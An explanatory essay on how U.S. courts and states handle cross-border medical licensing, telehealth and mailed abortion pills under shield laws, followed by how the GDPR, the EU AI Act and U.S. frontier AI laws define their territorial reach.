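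Early American states, however, seldom enforced their licensing laws and later repealed most of them. Hardiman acknowledged this, but thought it showed at worst that the original meaning of the First Amendment was unclear. He therefore relied mainly on practice since the late nineteenth century. His examples include a New Jersey food-store owner who diagnosed people's ailments. As he describes them, none involves a doctor in one state advising a patient in another. They are good evidence that states may require a licence to give medical advice, but weaker evidence that they may require one from a doctor already licensed in another state.

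Hardiman also thought that licensing does little damage to the values behind free speech. Without a New Jersey licence, MacDonald can still publish an article about childhood brain tumours for people there to read. She needs a licence only to advise a particular family in the state on what to do about their child.

With strict scrutiny ruled out, two milder tests remained. Rational-basis review requires little more than a sensible reason for a law. Intermediate scrutiny requires that a law serve an important public interest without burdening "substantially more speech than necessary." Hardiman found that New Jersey's law passed intermediate scrutiny, the stricter of the two, so he did not choose between them.

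The result depended on how heavy the burden was. The doctors accepted that New Jersey may insist on competence and good character, and they did not challenge any of its standards. They wanted the state to treat their home licences as permission to advise its residents. Hardiman considered the difference between that arrangement and New Jersey's actual process too "slight" to matter. Nothing in the complaint suggested that the fees were close to prohibitive or that tracking renewal dates took real effort. In his view, the doctors had plausibly shown only that they "desire not to assume additional burdens".

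### How the compact counted against the doctors

Hardiman describes the medical compact when he sets out the facts but does not name it in his reasoning. He does rely there on the doctors' own statement that New Jersey streamlines applications from out-of-state physicians, and he cites the same page of the court record for this as for the compact's timescale. The quicker route made it harder to argue that the licence was a serious obstacle. Stainton (2026) notes in *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth* that Massachusetts and Pennsylvania both belong to the compact.

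States created the compact to make the patient-location rule less burdensome for doctors, and the lighter burden now helps states defend the rule against doctors who object to it. California has not joined the compact, so this argument helps it less.

The burden also looks slight partly because the judges considered one state at a time. Several hundred dollars is not much to a neurosurgeon, but it is harder to justify for a single patient like J.A., whose annual scans have only once required MacDonald's advice. MacDonald has patients from across the country, so even if every state's fee is reasonable, the total can still reach the $90,000 she estimated. The complaint gave the court little of this information. Doctors who could document the total, and show how many patients they had turned away because of it, would have a stronger case, though New Jersey could still reply that it is responsible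 only for its own fee.

### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not unduly obstruct such commerce, even if Congress has not acted. Under this principle, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a law that favours local businesses over outsiders nearly always fails. A law that treats both alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits (*Pike v. Bruce Church*, 1970).

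The doctors argued that New Jersey's law failed the first test, because a specialist from another state needs an extra licence to compete with local ones. Hardiman disagreed, reasoning that a doctor in Newark needs the same New Jersey licence, and that a Newark specialist with patients across the country has the same trouble as MacDonald. The law disadvantages people who practise in many states, wherever they live. For the same reason, he rejected the claim under the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which forbids states to discriminate needlessly against residents of other states.

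The doctors relied mainly on a 1977 case about a North Carolina law that banned closed containers of apples from displaying any grade except the federal one. Growers in Washington state used their own grading system, which the trade trusted more, so the ban took away an advantage they had earned and made them do what North Carolina's growers already did. Hardiman found nothing comparable in New Jersey's licensing law, which does not favour methods peculiar to its own doctors. The plaintiffs themselves had argued that standards of competence are uniform across the country.

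On the second test, the doctors argued that New Jersey had relaxed its process for two years during the pandemic without anyone coming to harm, so the full process had no benefit that outweighed its burden. Hardiman doubted that this entitled judges to overrule the state, whose authority is unusually strong in medicine. Even if it did, a few more weeks, several hundred dollars and some unspecified paperwork for individual doctors did not substantially burden the interstate market. His court had already allowed Pennsylvania to make lawyers from other states sit its bar examination, which is surely a greater burden.

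The doctors used the waivers to show that the licence had little benefit, but they lost because they could not show that it was much of a burden. Counts of the New Jersey patients who lost contact with a specialist when the waiver ended, and of the specialists who stopped accepting patients from the state, would have been more useful evidence. Medicare claims might help with the first count.

The judges held that J.A.'s father lacked standing to claim that the law violates his right to direct his son's care, because the chance of another abnormal scan was too uncertain. They did not decide whether the law violates that right. He may bring the claim again, but he might have to wait until a scan is abnormal, which is when he would most want to call MacDonald immediately.

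The doctors had 14 days to request a rehearing and until 30 November 2026 to petition the Supreme Court, unless a justice extended that deadline or a rehearing request postponed it. It is hard to predict whether the Court would take such a case. On 16 November it declined to hear *Khatibi v. Yip*, a challenge to California's requirement that doctors' continuing-education courses cover implicit bias. Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Alito (Thomas, 2026), and Justice Gorsuch also wanted to take the case, but it needed four votes. The three justices may not vote the same way on a licensing case, because the dispute in *Khatibi* was about when a course counts as the government's own speech.

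### The parallel case in California

The Pacific Legal Foundation had filed a similar case against California's medical board in May 2024 on behalf of a patient, Shellye Horowitz, and a New York cancer specialist, Sean McBride (Trotter and Dutch, 2024, *McBride v. Hawkins Complaint*). Horowitz has haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder, and lives in Trinidad, a small town on California's northern coast. After years of looking for suitable care in California, she found it at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, more than seven hours away by car. While California's waiver lasted, her specialists there talked to her by telephone between visits. If they did so now without a California licence, they would risk up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

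Judge Mueller dismissed the complaint in November 2024 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. Her order, *McBride v. Lawson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), has a new title because the board had changed its president. She reached the same result as Hardiman by nearly opposite reasoning. In her view, a doctor who discusses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis or recovery is treating that patient, so the licensing law regulates conduct and California needs only a rational reason for it. A doctor in New York may tell a patient in California whether he performs a certain hand operation, but he needs a licence once his answer takes account of the patient's own hand.

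The plaintiffs asked Mueller to follow *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, had ruled for Ronald Hines, a retired vet. Hines answered emails from pet owners around the world, often for free. Texas disciplined him because it required vets to examine an animal, or visit where it lived, before giving advice. Willett (2024) observed in the opinion that Hines would not have had this problem if his patients had been people, because Texas allowed telemedicine for them. The court treated his emails as speech and blocked the rule under intermediate scrutiny.

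Mueller declined to follow *Hines*, partly because California does not require doctors to see anyone in person. She also objected that people go to professionals for their advice, so the reasoning in *Hines* would turn every professional service into specially protected speech. The two cases are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because Hines already had a Texas licence and the state was restricting how he could advise, while McBride and MacDonald object to the licence requirement itself.

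| Case | State's rule | How the court treated the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hines* (2024) | Vets must examine the animal or visit its home before advising | Speech | The vet won |
| *McBride* (2024) | Doctors need a Californian licence to treat people in California | Conduct | Dismissed, then appealed |
| *Chiles* (2026) | Therapists may not try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity | Speech, restricted by viewpoint | The therapist won |
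| *MacDonald* (2026) | Doctors need a New Jersey licence to advise people in New Jersey | Speech, restricted by content, with a long licensing tradition | The state won |

On commerce, Mueller applied a Ninth Circuit rule that higher compliance costs are not by themselves a significant burden. She attributed the cost of holding several licences to a doctor's decision to practise in several states. She also thought judges should hesitate to intervene when the people a law hurts most live in the state that made it, because they can ask their own legislators to change it. The failure of S.B. 1002 shows that this is a weak remedy for people with rare conditions, who are few in any one state and may be opposed by the medical board and the state's doctors.

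The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 13 April 2026, soon after *Chiles*. Clough (2026), in *'Gay Conversion' Ruling Nixes Telehealth Ban, 9th Circ. Told*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer relied on that decision, and in *Challenging the Constitutionality of Licensure Requirements Imposed by California and NJ*, McBride pointed to its 8–1 vote. *Chiles* undermines the first half of Mueller's reasoning. She had relied heavily on *Tingley v. Ferguson*, a 2022 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld Washington's ban on conversion therapy for minors as a regulation of conduct, and the Supreme Court has now rejected that approach.

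But Mueller also argued that even if some of the doctors' talk were pure speech, a lenient test should apply because states have restricted medical practice for so long. Hardiman later decided *MacDonald* on similar grounds, and *Chiles* does not rule out this argument.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Caleb Trotter, also told the judges that California already lets doctors in other states write prescriptions for its residents, so it has little reason to be stricter about a telephone call. Caruso (2026), in *Can California silence a doctor-patient phone call?*, reports the argument without explaining which prescriptions Trotter meant. His claim cannot be true of all prescriptions from out-of-state doctors, because California prosecuted Christian Hageseth for prescribing from Colorado to a student in California. Trotter may have been thinking of patients who see a doctor in another state and bring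 the prescription home, which the court in Hageseth's case expressly left open.

The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges California's unconstitutional telehealth restrictions* lists the case as active. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Horowitz and McBride, two federal appeals courts will disagree about whether a state can require its own licence for a medical conversation, and the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take up the question. Even then the plaintiffs' victory would be limited, because Trotter argued only about consultations before treatment and follow-up calls after it. A state can much more easily classify prescribing a drug or performing a procedure as conduct, so doing either for a patient in California would probably still require a Californian licence.

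## Cross-border abortion pills and the limits of enforcement, 2005 to 2026

The specialists who challenged New Jersey's and California's licensing laws wanted to give care that both states allow, and New Jersey would probably have licensed Shannon MacDonald if she had applied. A licence would not help a doctor who prescribes abortion pills to someone in a state that bans abortion. The doctor's own state may treat the prescription as ordinary medicine and refuse to punish her.

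The treatment is easy to provide from a distance because both drugs can arrive by post. The patient takes mifepristone, which stops the pregnancy from growing, and then misoprostol, which empties the uterus. The process usually takes one or two days.

### Blocking Women on Web

In 2005, the Dutch doctor Rebecca Gomperts founded Women on Web, a non-profit that provides abortion pills through its website. It has helped more than 160,000 people obtain the pills, according to *Abortion Access Denied*, its joint study with the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which measures internet censorship.

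Governments that object to the service have little power over doctors abroad, so some have turned to internet providers at home to block its website. A provider can do this by giving the user's browser a false address for the site, or by cutting the connection when the browser sends the site's name. OONI analysed tests that volunteers ran between November 2025 and April 2026, and found signs of blocking in Iran, Türkiye, the Philippines, South Korea, Spain, Kuwait and Argentina. The evidence is strongest for Iran, where 21 of 25 tested networks blocked the main site. It is weaker for Kuwait, which had few tests, and the month-long interruption in Argentina may have been accidental.

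South Korea has tried hardest to keep Women on Web out. Its communications regulator blocked the site in 2019 because it considered connecting women with overseas pharmacists a breach of the country's pharmacy law. The Constitutional Court overturned the abortion ban that year, but abortion pills remained unapproved, and a court refused to lift the block in May 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. Internet providers also blocked three alternative sites that Women on Web set up.

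Spain permits abortion, but its networks began blocking Women on Web's main site in February 2020. According to OONI, the Spanish Supreme Court ordered in October 2022 that the site be restored except for the section used for pill consultations. The medicines agency told the court in July 2023 that this was technically impossible. Women on Web's *404* argues that the agency should therefore have restored the whole site. Several Spanish networks were still blocking all of it in 2026, so their users could not read even its lawful information about abortion in Spain.

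The blocks make the service harder to find but do not shut it down. Most of the 18 Women on Web addresses that OONI examined were accessible worldwide. Many people in Iran got around the block with virtual private networks or satellite internet. Women on Web stopped serving the country in mid-2025 only because airstrikes and conflict made deliveries unreliable. It received more than 10,000 requests from the Philippines in 2025, although some networks there may have been blocking the site since January. These accounts come from Women on Web itself, and they cannot show how many people gave up when the page failed to load.

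### Aid Access and the FDA

Gomperts started a separate service for Americans, Aid Access, in 2018. She reviewed patients' online consultations from Austria and sent prescriptions to a pharmacy in India, which posted the pills to the United States. In March 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, sent Aid Access a warning letter telling it to stop supplying Americans with unapproved drugs.

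The FDA has authority over medicines that enter the country, but Gomperts, her medical licence and the pharmacy were all abroad. Officials could intercept only the parcels they found. In September 2019, Gomperts sued the FDA in a federal court in Idaho, alleging that it had seized some of her patients' pills. The court dismissed her case in 2020 but did not order her to stop prescribing, and Aid Access continued to operate.

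In 2023 Aid Access began using clinicians in American states that had promised to protect them. The pills no longer had to pass through customs, but the prescribers were now in a country whose states must usually enforce one another's judgments and return one another's fugitives. The prescribers needed laws that would limit both duties.

### How shield laws work

A shield law forbids a state's officials to help another state punish care that is legal in their own state. Several states passed such laws after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). At least eight had one by October 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

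New York law bars state and local employees from using public time, money or other resources to help impose liability or professional sanctions for "legally protected health activity occurring in this state". The state's protections extend well beyond that clause, and one bill recorded in *Approval Memorandum No. 71* amended ten bodies of state law, including those on education, insurance and criminal procedure.

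This table draws on the Louisiana Department of Justice's *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*, in which three states that oppose shield laws listed those laws' usual provisions.

| What another state might do | How shield laws commonly respond |
|---|---|
| Demand records or testimony | Forbid officials, and sometimes private organisations, to cooperate |
| Request extradition | Bar it |
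| Try to collect on a court judgment | Refuse to recognise the judgment |
| Complain to the prescriber's licensing board | Forbid discipline for prescribing or posting the pills |
| Look for the prescriber's name | Allow anonymous or nearly anonymous posting and withhold prescription data |
| Hope that insurers will drop the prescriber | Forbid insurers to end or refuse cover for this reason |
| Sue the prescriber | In some states, let the prescriber sue back |

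Protecting a doctor's home licence is especially important because losing it would end her practice even if she never paid a fine or went to prison. New York and California also remain outside the interstate medical licensing compact, under which one state's discipline can spread to others.

### Extradition without flight

The Constitution requires a state to hand over a person charged with a crime elsewhere who "shall flee from Justice, and be found in another State". The Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987) that federal courts can order a governor to comply. But a doctor who stayed in New York has not fled from Louisiana. In *Hyatt v. Corkran* (1903), the Court held that New York did not have to surrender a man to Tennessee because he was outside Tennessee at the time of the alleged crime.

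Many state laws also allow a governor to surrender someone whose actions elsewhere caused a crime in the requesting state, but do not require it. New York's shield law bars its governor from doing so in cases of protected care, unless the other state alleges that the accused was physically there and then fled. California leaves the decision to its governor.

In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in New Paltz, New York, for prescribing abortion pills to a pregnant minor. It also indicted the girl's mother, who lived in Louisiana and turned herself in to the police. On 13 February, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rejected Louisiana's request to extradite Carpenter.

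Hochul's refusal did not end the case against Carpenter. Louisiana can arrest her if she goes there, and the governor of a third state might hand her over if she travels to that state. Shield laws therefore protect doctors best if they stay in their home state or travel only to states that are unlikely to hand them over.

In January 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, refused to extradite a doctor whom Louisiana accused of posting abortion pills to a woman there. Fortiér (2026), in *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor*, reports that one candidate to succeed him, Xavier Becerra, promised to deny such requests, while another, Steve Hilton, promised to honour them because Louisiana "is trying to uphold what its people voted for". A bill in the California legislature would have required every governor to refuse. But in September Newsom vetoed a bill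 to block extraditions of abortion providers, according to Henderson (2026), in *At Least 6 Hospitals Have Caved to Trump Shakedown on Trans Kids*. Whether California extradites a doctor can therefore depend on an election held after the doctor wrote the prescription.

### The Texas judgment against Margaret Carpenter

Texas sued Carpenter instead of charging her with a crime. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed the suit in December 2024 over her prescribing abortion pills by telehealth to a woman near Dallas. Carpenter did not appear, so the Texas court entered a default judgment on 13 February 2025, the same day Hochul refused Louisiana's request.

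The court held that Carpenter had performed an unlawful abortion in Texas and practised medicine there without a licence. The licensing claim relied on the patient-location rule, which California had used against Christian Hageseth. The court ordered her to pay $100,000 plus about $13,000 in fees and costs, and to stop prescribing abortion drugs to Texans.

Carpenter lives and works in New York, so Texas asked a court there to adopt the judgment and authorise its collection. The request first went to Taylor Bruck, the acting clerk of Ulster County, who rejected it in March 2025 and again in July, citing the shield law. Texas then sued Bruck to make him file the papers.

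New York's court rules forbid clerks to refuse papers unless a statute, rule or order "specifically" directs them to. Paxton's office argued in the State of Texas' *Petitioner’s Memorandum of Law Opposing Respondent’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the shield law does not mention clerks or filings. It wanted Bruck to accept the papers so that Carpenter could raise the law as a defence and a judge could rule on it. Bruck's lawyers, Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel, replied in their *Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Respondent’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the shield law's ban covers every local employee and any use of public resources, so legislators did not need to list clerks separately.

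Justice David Gandin agreed with Bruck and dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. Texas had also argued that its judgment did not expressly place Carpenter in New York when she prescribed the pills. Gandin found it enough that a public court record described her as a New York physician who had worked by telehealth, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck*. Under the Texas judgment, she practiced medicine in Texas, where the patient was, while New York's shield law treats the same care as occurring in New York.

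Gandin did not decide whether the Constitution allows New York to reject the judgment. He denied a request by the state's attorney general, Letitia James, to join the case because he thought that question was not before him. Texas appealed in November, James cross-appealed in December, and both appeals were pending in April 2026.

The ruling follows the statute's broad wording, but Texas has a reasonable complaint about the procedure. New York let a clerk stop Texas's request before any judge considered whether the Constitution required New York to honour the judgment.

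### When a state may refuse another state's judgment

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that the duty to give another state's judgments "full faith and credit" has no general exception for public policy. New York therefore cannot reject the Texas judgment merely because its own policy supports access to abortion.

Bruck's lawyers relied on an exception for penal judgments, under which states need not enforce another state's penal laws. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished penal laws, which punish an offence against the public, from laws that compensate an injured person. In *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918), New York's highest court applied this distinction and allowed a claim under Massachusetts's wrongful-death law because the money would go to the dead man's family.

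Some federal courts ask whether the wrong was to an individual or to the public, where the money goes, and whether the amount is wholly disproportionate to the harm. Texas argued that its law protects an individual unborn child. It admitted that the state receives the money but said no one else is likely to sue, since a parent who chose an abortion will not seek damages for it. It also cited awards of $125,000 and $250,000 for the death of an unborn child to argue that $100,000 is proportionate.

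Bruck's lawyers answered that if no family member has a grievance, Texas must be punishing a public wrong. Only the attorney general can bring the claim, and the payment does not depend on anyone proving a loss. Texas itself calls the payment a "civil penalty" in its memorandum. On these facts, New York's argument that the judgment is penal is stronger.

Texas's stronger argument is that the exception does not cover civil money judgments at all. According to its memorandum, the Supreme Court has never applied the exception to one, and in 1935 the Court expressly left open whether a state must honour a judgment based on another state's penal law. Among the cases Bruck cited, Texas found only one in which a court had refused to enforce a civil money judgment because it was penal, and that case concerned a breach of billboard rules.

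Enforcing the order to stop prescribing in New York raises a separate problem. *Baker* held that injunctions are not exempt from full faith and credit, but that each state controls how it enforces them. Texas argued that an injunction prevents future harm and so cannot be a punishment. Bruck's lawyers doubted that a New York court could hold Carpenter in contempt for breaking Texas rules while she was at home in New York.

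The exception would be harder to use against an injured patient. If pills from New York harmed a woman in Texas and she won compensation there, her judgment would be a private remedy, which *Huntington* distinguishes from punishment. A shield law that defeated her claim would have a much weaker constitutional basis than one that blocks a penalty payable to Texas. Bruck's lawyers told Gandin that he did not need to consider this situation.

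### Two claims to decide

Texas and Louisiana apply the same rule as New York and California, so they can reasonably ask why their version should count for less. Their voters elected the legislators who banned abortion, a choice *Dobbs* allows. If a doctor in another state can still mail pills into Texas or Louisiana, that other state's voters have partly undone the ban.

The scale of the practice supports this complaint. Louisiana's Supreme Court filing cites a Society of Family Planning estimate that drugs from other states account for about 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas. The figures also show that many people in those states want the service.

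New York bases its claim on its authority over its own doctors. Carpenter broke no New York law, and the state sees no reason to spend public money helping another government punish her. James put the point more broadly in a statement quoted by Ms. Magazine's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton Foiled* (2025): "Texas has no authority in New York". Bruck's lawyers accepted that each state may control abortion-related conduct within its jurisdiction, and argued only that other states may decline to help.

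That position is consistent with the patient-location rule, because Texas can have the power to make a rule without being entitled to New York's help in enforcing it. But some shield laws, which Louisiana calls "swords disguised as shields" in its filing, do more than withhold help. A state that hides a prescriber's name, forbids insurers to drop her and lets her sue those who sue her is actively protecting conduct that it knows is illegal where the patient lives.

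The patient-location rule is meant to protect patients, but a woman who orders abortion pills has chosen the treatment her state forbids. Her state claims to protect the fetus, and sometimes her as well. She may need that protection if someone pressured her or the pills were unsafe. Otherwise she has little reason to complain, so officials may never learn who sent the pills.

### The Supreme Court and the end of two Texas suits

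Louisiana, Alabama and Arkansas asked the Supreme Court on 30 September 2026 to hear a challenge to the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California, according to the Associated Press' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026). A state can sue another state directly in the Supreme Court, but only with the Court's permission. New York's governor and attorney general promised to defend the state's law, according to *Three states challenge New York abortion shield law at Supreme Court* (2026).

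The three states argue that shield laws violate the full faith and credit clause, the equal sovereignty of the states and the limits on state interference with interstate commerce. They also call the laws a public nuisance under federal common law. Full faith and credit is probably their best argument against a refusal to recognise judgments, but it is less convincing against a refusal to investigate, because an investigation may begin before any court has ruled.

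Even if the states won completely, Carpenter might not be sent to Louisiana. Without the shield law, New York's governor could choose to surrender her, but under *Hyatt* the Constitution still would not require it. The states might gain more from being able to collect money judgments and obtain records.

On the day they went to the Supreme Court, the three states also filed suit in a federal court in Louisiana against every provider they could identify. They told the Supreme Court that shield laws had made providers hard to find.

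Texas moved in the other direction after its November election. On 20 November, Paxton dropped two suits that aimed to stop providers in California and Delaware from posting pills to Texans (Runnels, *Texas drops abortion pill suits against out-of-state providers*, 2026). The ban remains, but his incoming successor, Nathan Johnson, had promised not to continue such litigation (The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers*, 2026).

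### What a host state can reach

California succeeded against Hageseth partly because his home state, Colorado, did not protect him. Texas and Louisiana claim similar authority over Carpenter under their laws, but New York has refused to hand her over or help collect the money.

A host state that cannot get this help can act only against people and property within its reach. If Carpenter had a bank account in Texas, the state could try to collect from it. Louisiana could prosecute the girl's mother because she was in the state, even though Carpenter had written the prescription. Such enforcement may fall on relatives, friends and others who are less responsible than the provider.

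Intermediaries can also help regulators enforce the law, as internet providers did in Spain and South Korea by blocking websites. But a block may restrict lawful material, and users can often get around it. The FDA had a similar problem with parcels from India. Action against an intermediary works best when the service cannot easily replace it.

A national regulator might be able to restrict cross-border prescribing in ways that a single state cannot. Louisiana has sued over the federal rules that allow doctors to prescribe mifepristone remotely. Hoodline's *Texas Appeals As Ulster Clerk Stands Firm In Abortion Judgment Showdown* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court briefly restored telehealth access to the drug in early May 2026 while an appeals court's decision was under review. A federal restriction would bind the manufacturer, pharmacies and doctors in every state, and no shield law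 could override it. It would also limit remote prescribing for patients in New York and California, where abortion is legal.

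## How AI laws define their own territorial reach, 2018 to 2026

Courts often had to decide how far medical practice laws reached, but laws on data and AI usually define their own reach because the companies they regulate served people across borders from the start. The European Union set the pattern with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018.

### Europe's data-protection model

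The GDPR covers a company with an establishment in the Union when it handles personal data as part of that establishment's activities. Article 3 extends the law to companies with no presence there if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behavior there. Those people's nationality and residence are irrelevant, so the law can also protect visitors.

However, a foreign company that offers a service must have aimed it at people in the Union. Prices in euros or delivery to France would be evidence of that, but a website that Europeans can open is not enough by itself. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, give the example of an American on holiday in Europe who downloads a news app aimed only at the American market. The GDPR does not apply to the data the app collects. It probably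 would not apply to the Californian in Munich either if the Texan company markets its health agent only to Americans, unless the agent also tracks her health or movements there.

A foreign company within the GDPR's reach must usually appoint a representative in the Union, who receives letters from regulators and complaints from the public. The EDPB accepts that authorities generally cannot fine the representative for the company's own breaches. The representative therefore gives regulators a point of contact, but not a licence they could revoke.

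Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service for police, had not appointed a representative in the European Union. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, noting that the earlier fines had not changed its conduct. Clearview, which has no office in the Union, called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The regulator then began investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which might matter if they travelled to Europe.

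A company with establishments in the Union has a significant advantage, because it deals mainly with one lead authority on cross-border matters, the one in the country of its main establishment. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB makes a binding decision. This resembles Europe's country-of-origin rule for telemedicine, except that the GDPR is largely the same law across the Union and only the supervisor depends on where the company is.

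In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the Union, so Italy's data protection authority could act alone when it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In February 2024 its Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. Having a single supervisor gives foreign companies a reason to set up in the Union, where regulators can reach them.

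It also makes everyone else wait for that supervisor. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints with the Austrian and Belgian authorities, accusing Facebook and Instagram of forcing users to consent to personalised advertising. Both complaints went to Ireland, where their owner, Meta, has its European headquarters. In its draft decisions, the Irish authority accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users justified the advertising. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the Irish authority in December 2022. The Irish authority announced fines of €390 million the following month, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

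The case supports the worry that a home regulator may be slow and lenient towards a large local employer, but it also shows that a joint body, which telemedicine lacks, can correct the result. A reform that entered into force in January 2026 and applies from April 2027 sets common rules for handling complaints and will normally give lead authorities 12 to 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to another 12 for complex cases. These deadlines should help, though a complex case could meet them and still take more than two years to reach the other authorities for comment.

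### Article 2 of the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers an AI system under its own name is the system's "provider", even if another company developed the model. A "deployer" is anyone who uses the system professionally. In the Munich case, the Texan company is therefore the provider of the health agent. Its customer has no duties as a deployer because she uses the agent only for personal purposes.

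Article 2 lists who comes under the Act. The table applies the grounds that matter most here, using the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

| Ground | Who comes under it | Munich case |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1)(a) | Providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based | The company, if it offers the agent to customers in the Union |
| 2(1)(b) | Deployers established or located in the Union | Nobody, but a Munich clinic that used the agent would qualify |
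| 2(1)(c) | Providers and deployers elsewhere, if the system's output is used in the Union | The company, if the literal wording decides |
| 2(1)(g) | Affected persons located in the Union | The woman, although she lives in California |

Ground (c) is the broadest. The Act defines an AI system's output to include recommendations and decisions, so the agent's choice of tablets and its order for them should count as output, and the woman relied on both in Munich. Read literally, ground (c) covers the company even if it has never advertised in Europe and does not know that she left California.

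The Act's preamble suggests a narrower rule, which covers foreign companies only where the output is "intended to be used in the Union". The stated aim is to stop European companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad, for example by transferring data to a foreign contractor whose AI system analyses it and returns the results. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

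The narrower reading seems more workable, since otherwise every American AI company would come under the Act whenever a customer flew to Europe. But intention is harder to deny when the system acts than when it only answers questions. The pharmacy's order had to include a delivery address in Munich, so the company's records would show where she was going to take the tablets. Regulators might treat such an order as intended for use in the Union, even if the company did not aim its marketing there. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

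The output test can also fail to cover people in the Union. Suppose an employer in Texas uses an agent to rank applicants for a job in Austin, and one of them lives in Berlin. The employer uses the ranking in Texas, so ground (c) arguably does not apply. The Berlin applicant is an affected person under ground (g), which gives her whatever rights the Act provides for affected people but does not by itself make the employer a regulated deployer. A test based on where the affected person is would protect her better, but the employer would owe duties in every country from which someone might apply.

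### Duties and supervisors under the AI Act

As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and many agents covered by the Act are not in that category. A system is high-risk if it serves one of eight listed purposes, which include decisions about jobs and education, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU safety laws. In health, the listed purposes include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not replacing a traveller's lost tablets.

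The Texan agent might still be high-risk as a medical device. Software intended to guide treatment can count as a device, and the safety laws listed in the Act when it was adopted in 2024 included medical-device law. The category applies only if an outside body must assess the device.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, a company that runs a health agent mainly has to avoid the practices the Act prohibits and tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

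The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models and many of the systems they build on their own models. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the Texan company uses another developer's model, the AI Office can question that developer about the model's weaknesses, while a German authority supervises the agent. This split matches the division of responsibility between developer and deployer, but neither regulator can examine the whole chain without the other's help.

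For systems under national supervision, the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority. Each country can investigate a system that reaches its market. If the problem extends beyond its borders, the country must inform the Commission and the other countries, and its measures stand unless one of them objects within three months. This approach comes from product safety law, which lets any country that finds a dangerous product take it off the shelves. A single authority can therefore start a case over a foreign AI agent without waiting for a lead authority such as Ireland's, but 27 authorities might ask the same company for documents.

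Foreign providers of high-risk systems and foreign developers of most general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the Union, but the provider of an ordinary agent need not. If ground (c) covers the Texan company only because a customer went on holiday, German officials may therefore have nobody in Europe to act against. They are also unlikely to collect a fine in the United States, because the California and Texas statutes for enforcing foreign money judgments exclude fines and other penalties.

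### What triggers the American frontier laws

Some American states instead regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, known as "frontier" models. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws and finds that they largely agree on whom to regulate. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with high annual revenue, more than $500 million in California and New York.

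| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Computing power and revenue | Computing power and revenue | Computing power and revenue |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with similar disclosure | Required |

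The trigger is therefore the developer's size, not where the developer or user is located. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but almost any publicly available model would meet that territorial condition. California is in a stronger position because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there, so it can regulate them as their home jurisdiction. New York and Illinois have to rely mostly on their residents' use of the models.

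States can share a trigger like this because the duties are compatible. A developer can publish one safety framework that satisfies all three laws, just as the British reinsurers in the 1993 Supreme Court case could obey both British and American law. Where the laws differ, it can follow the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 24 hours will meet the usual deadlines in all three states, although it still has to check which events count as incidents under each law.

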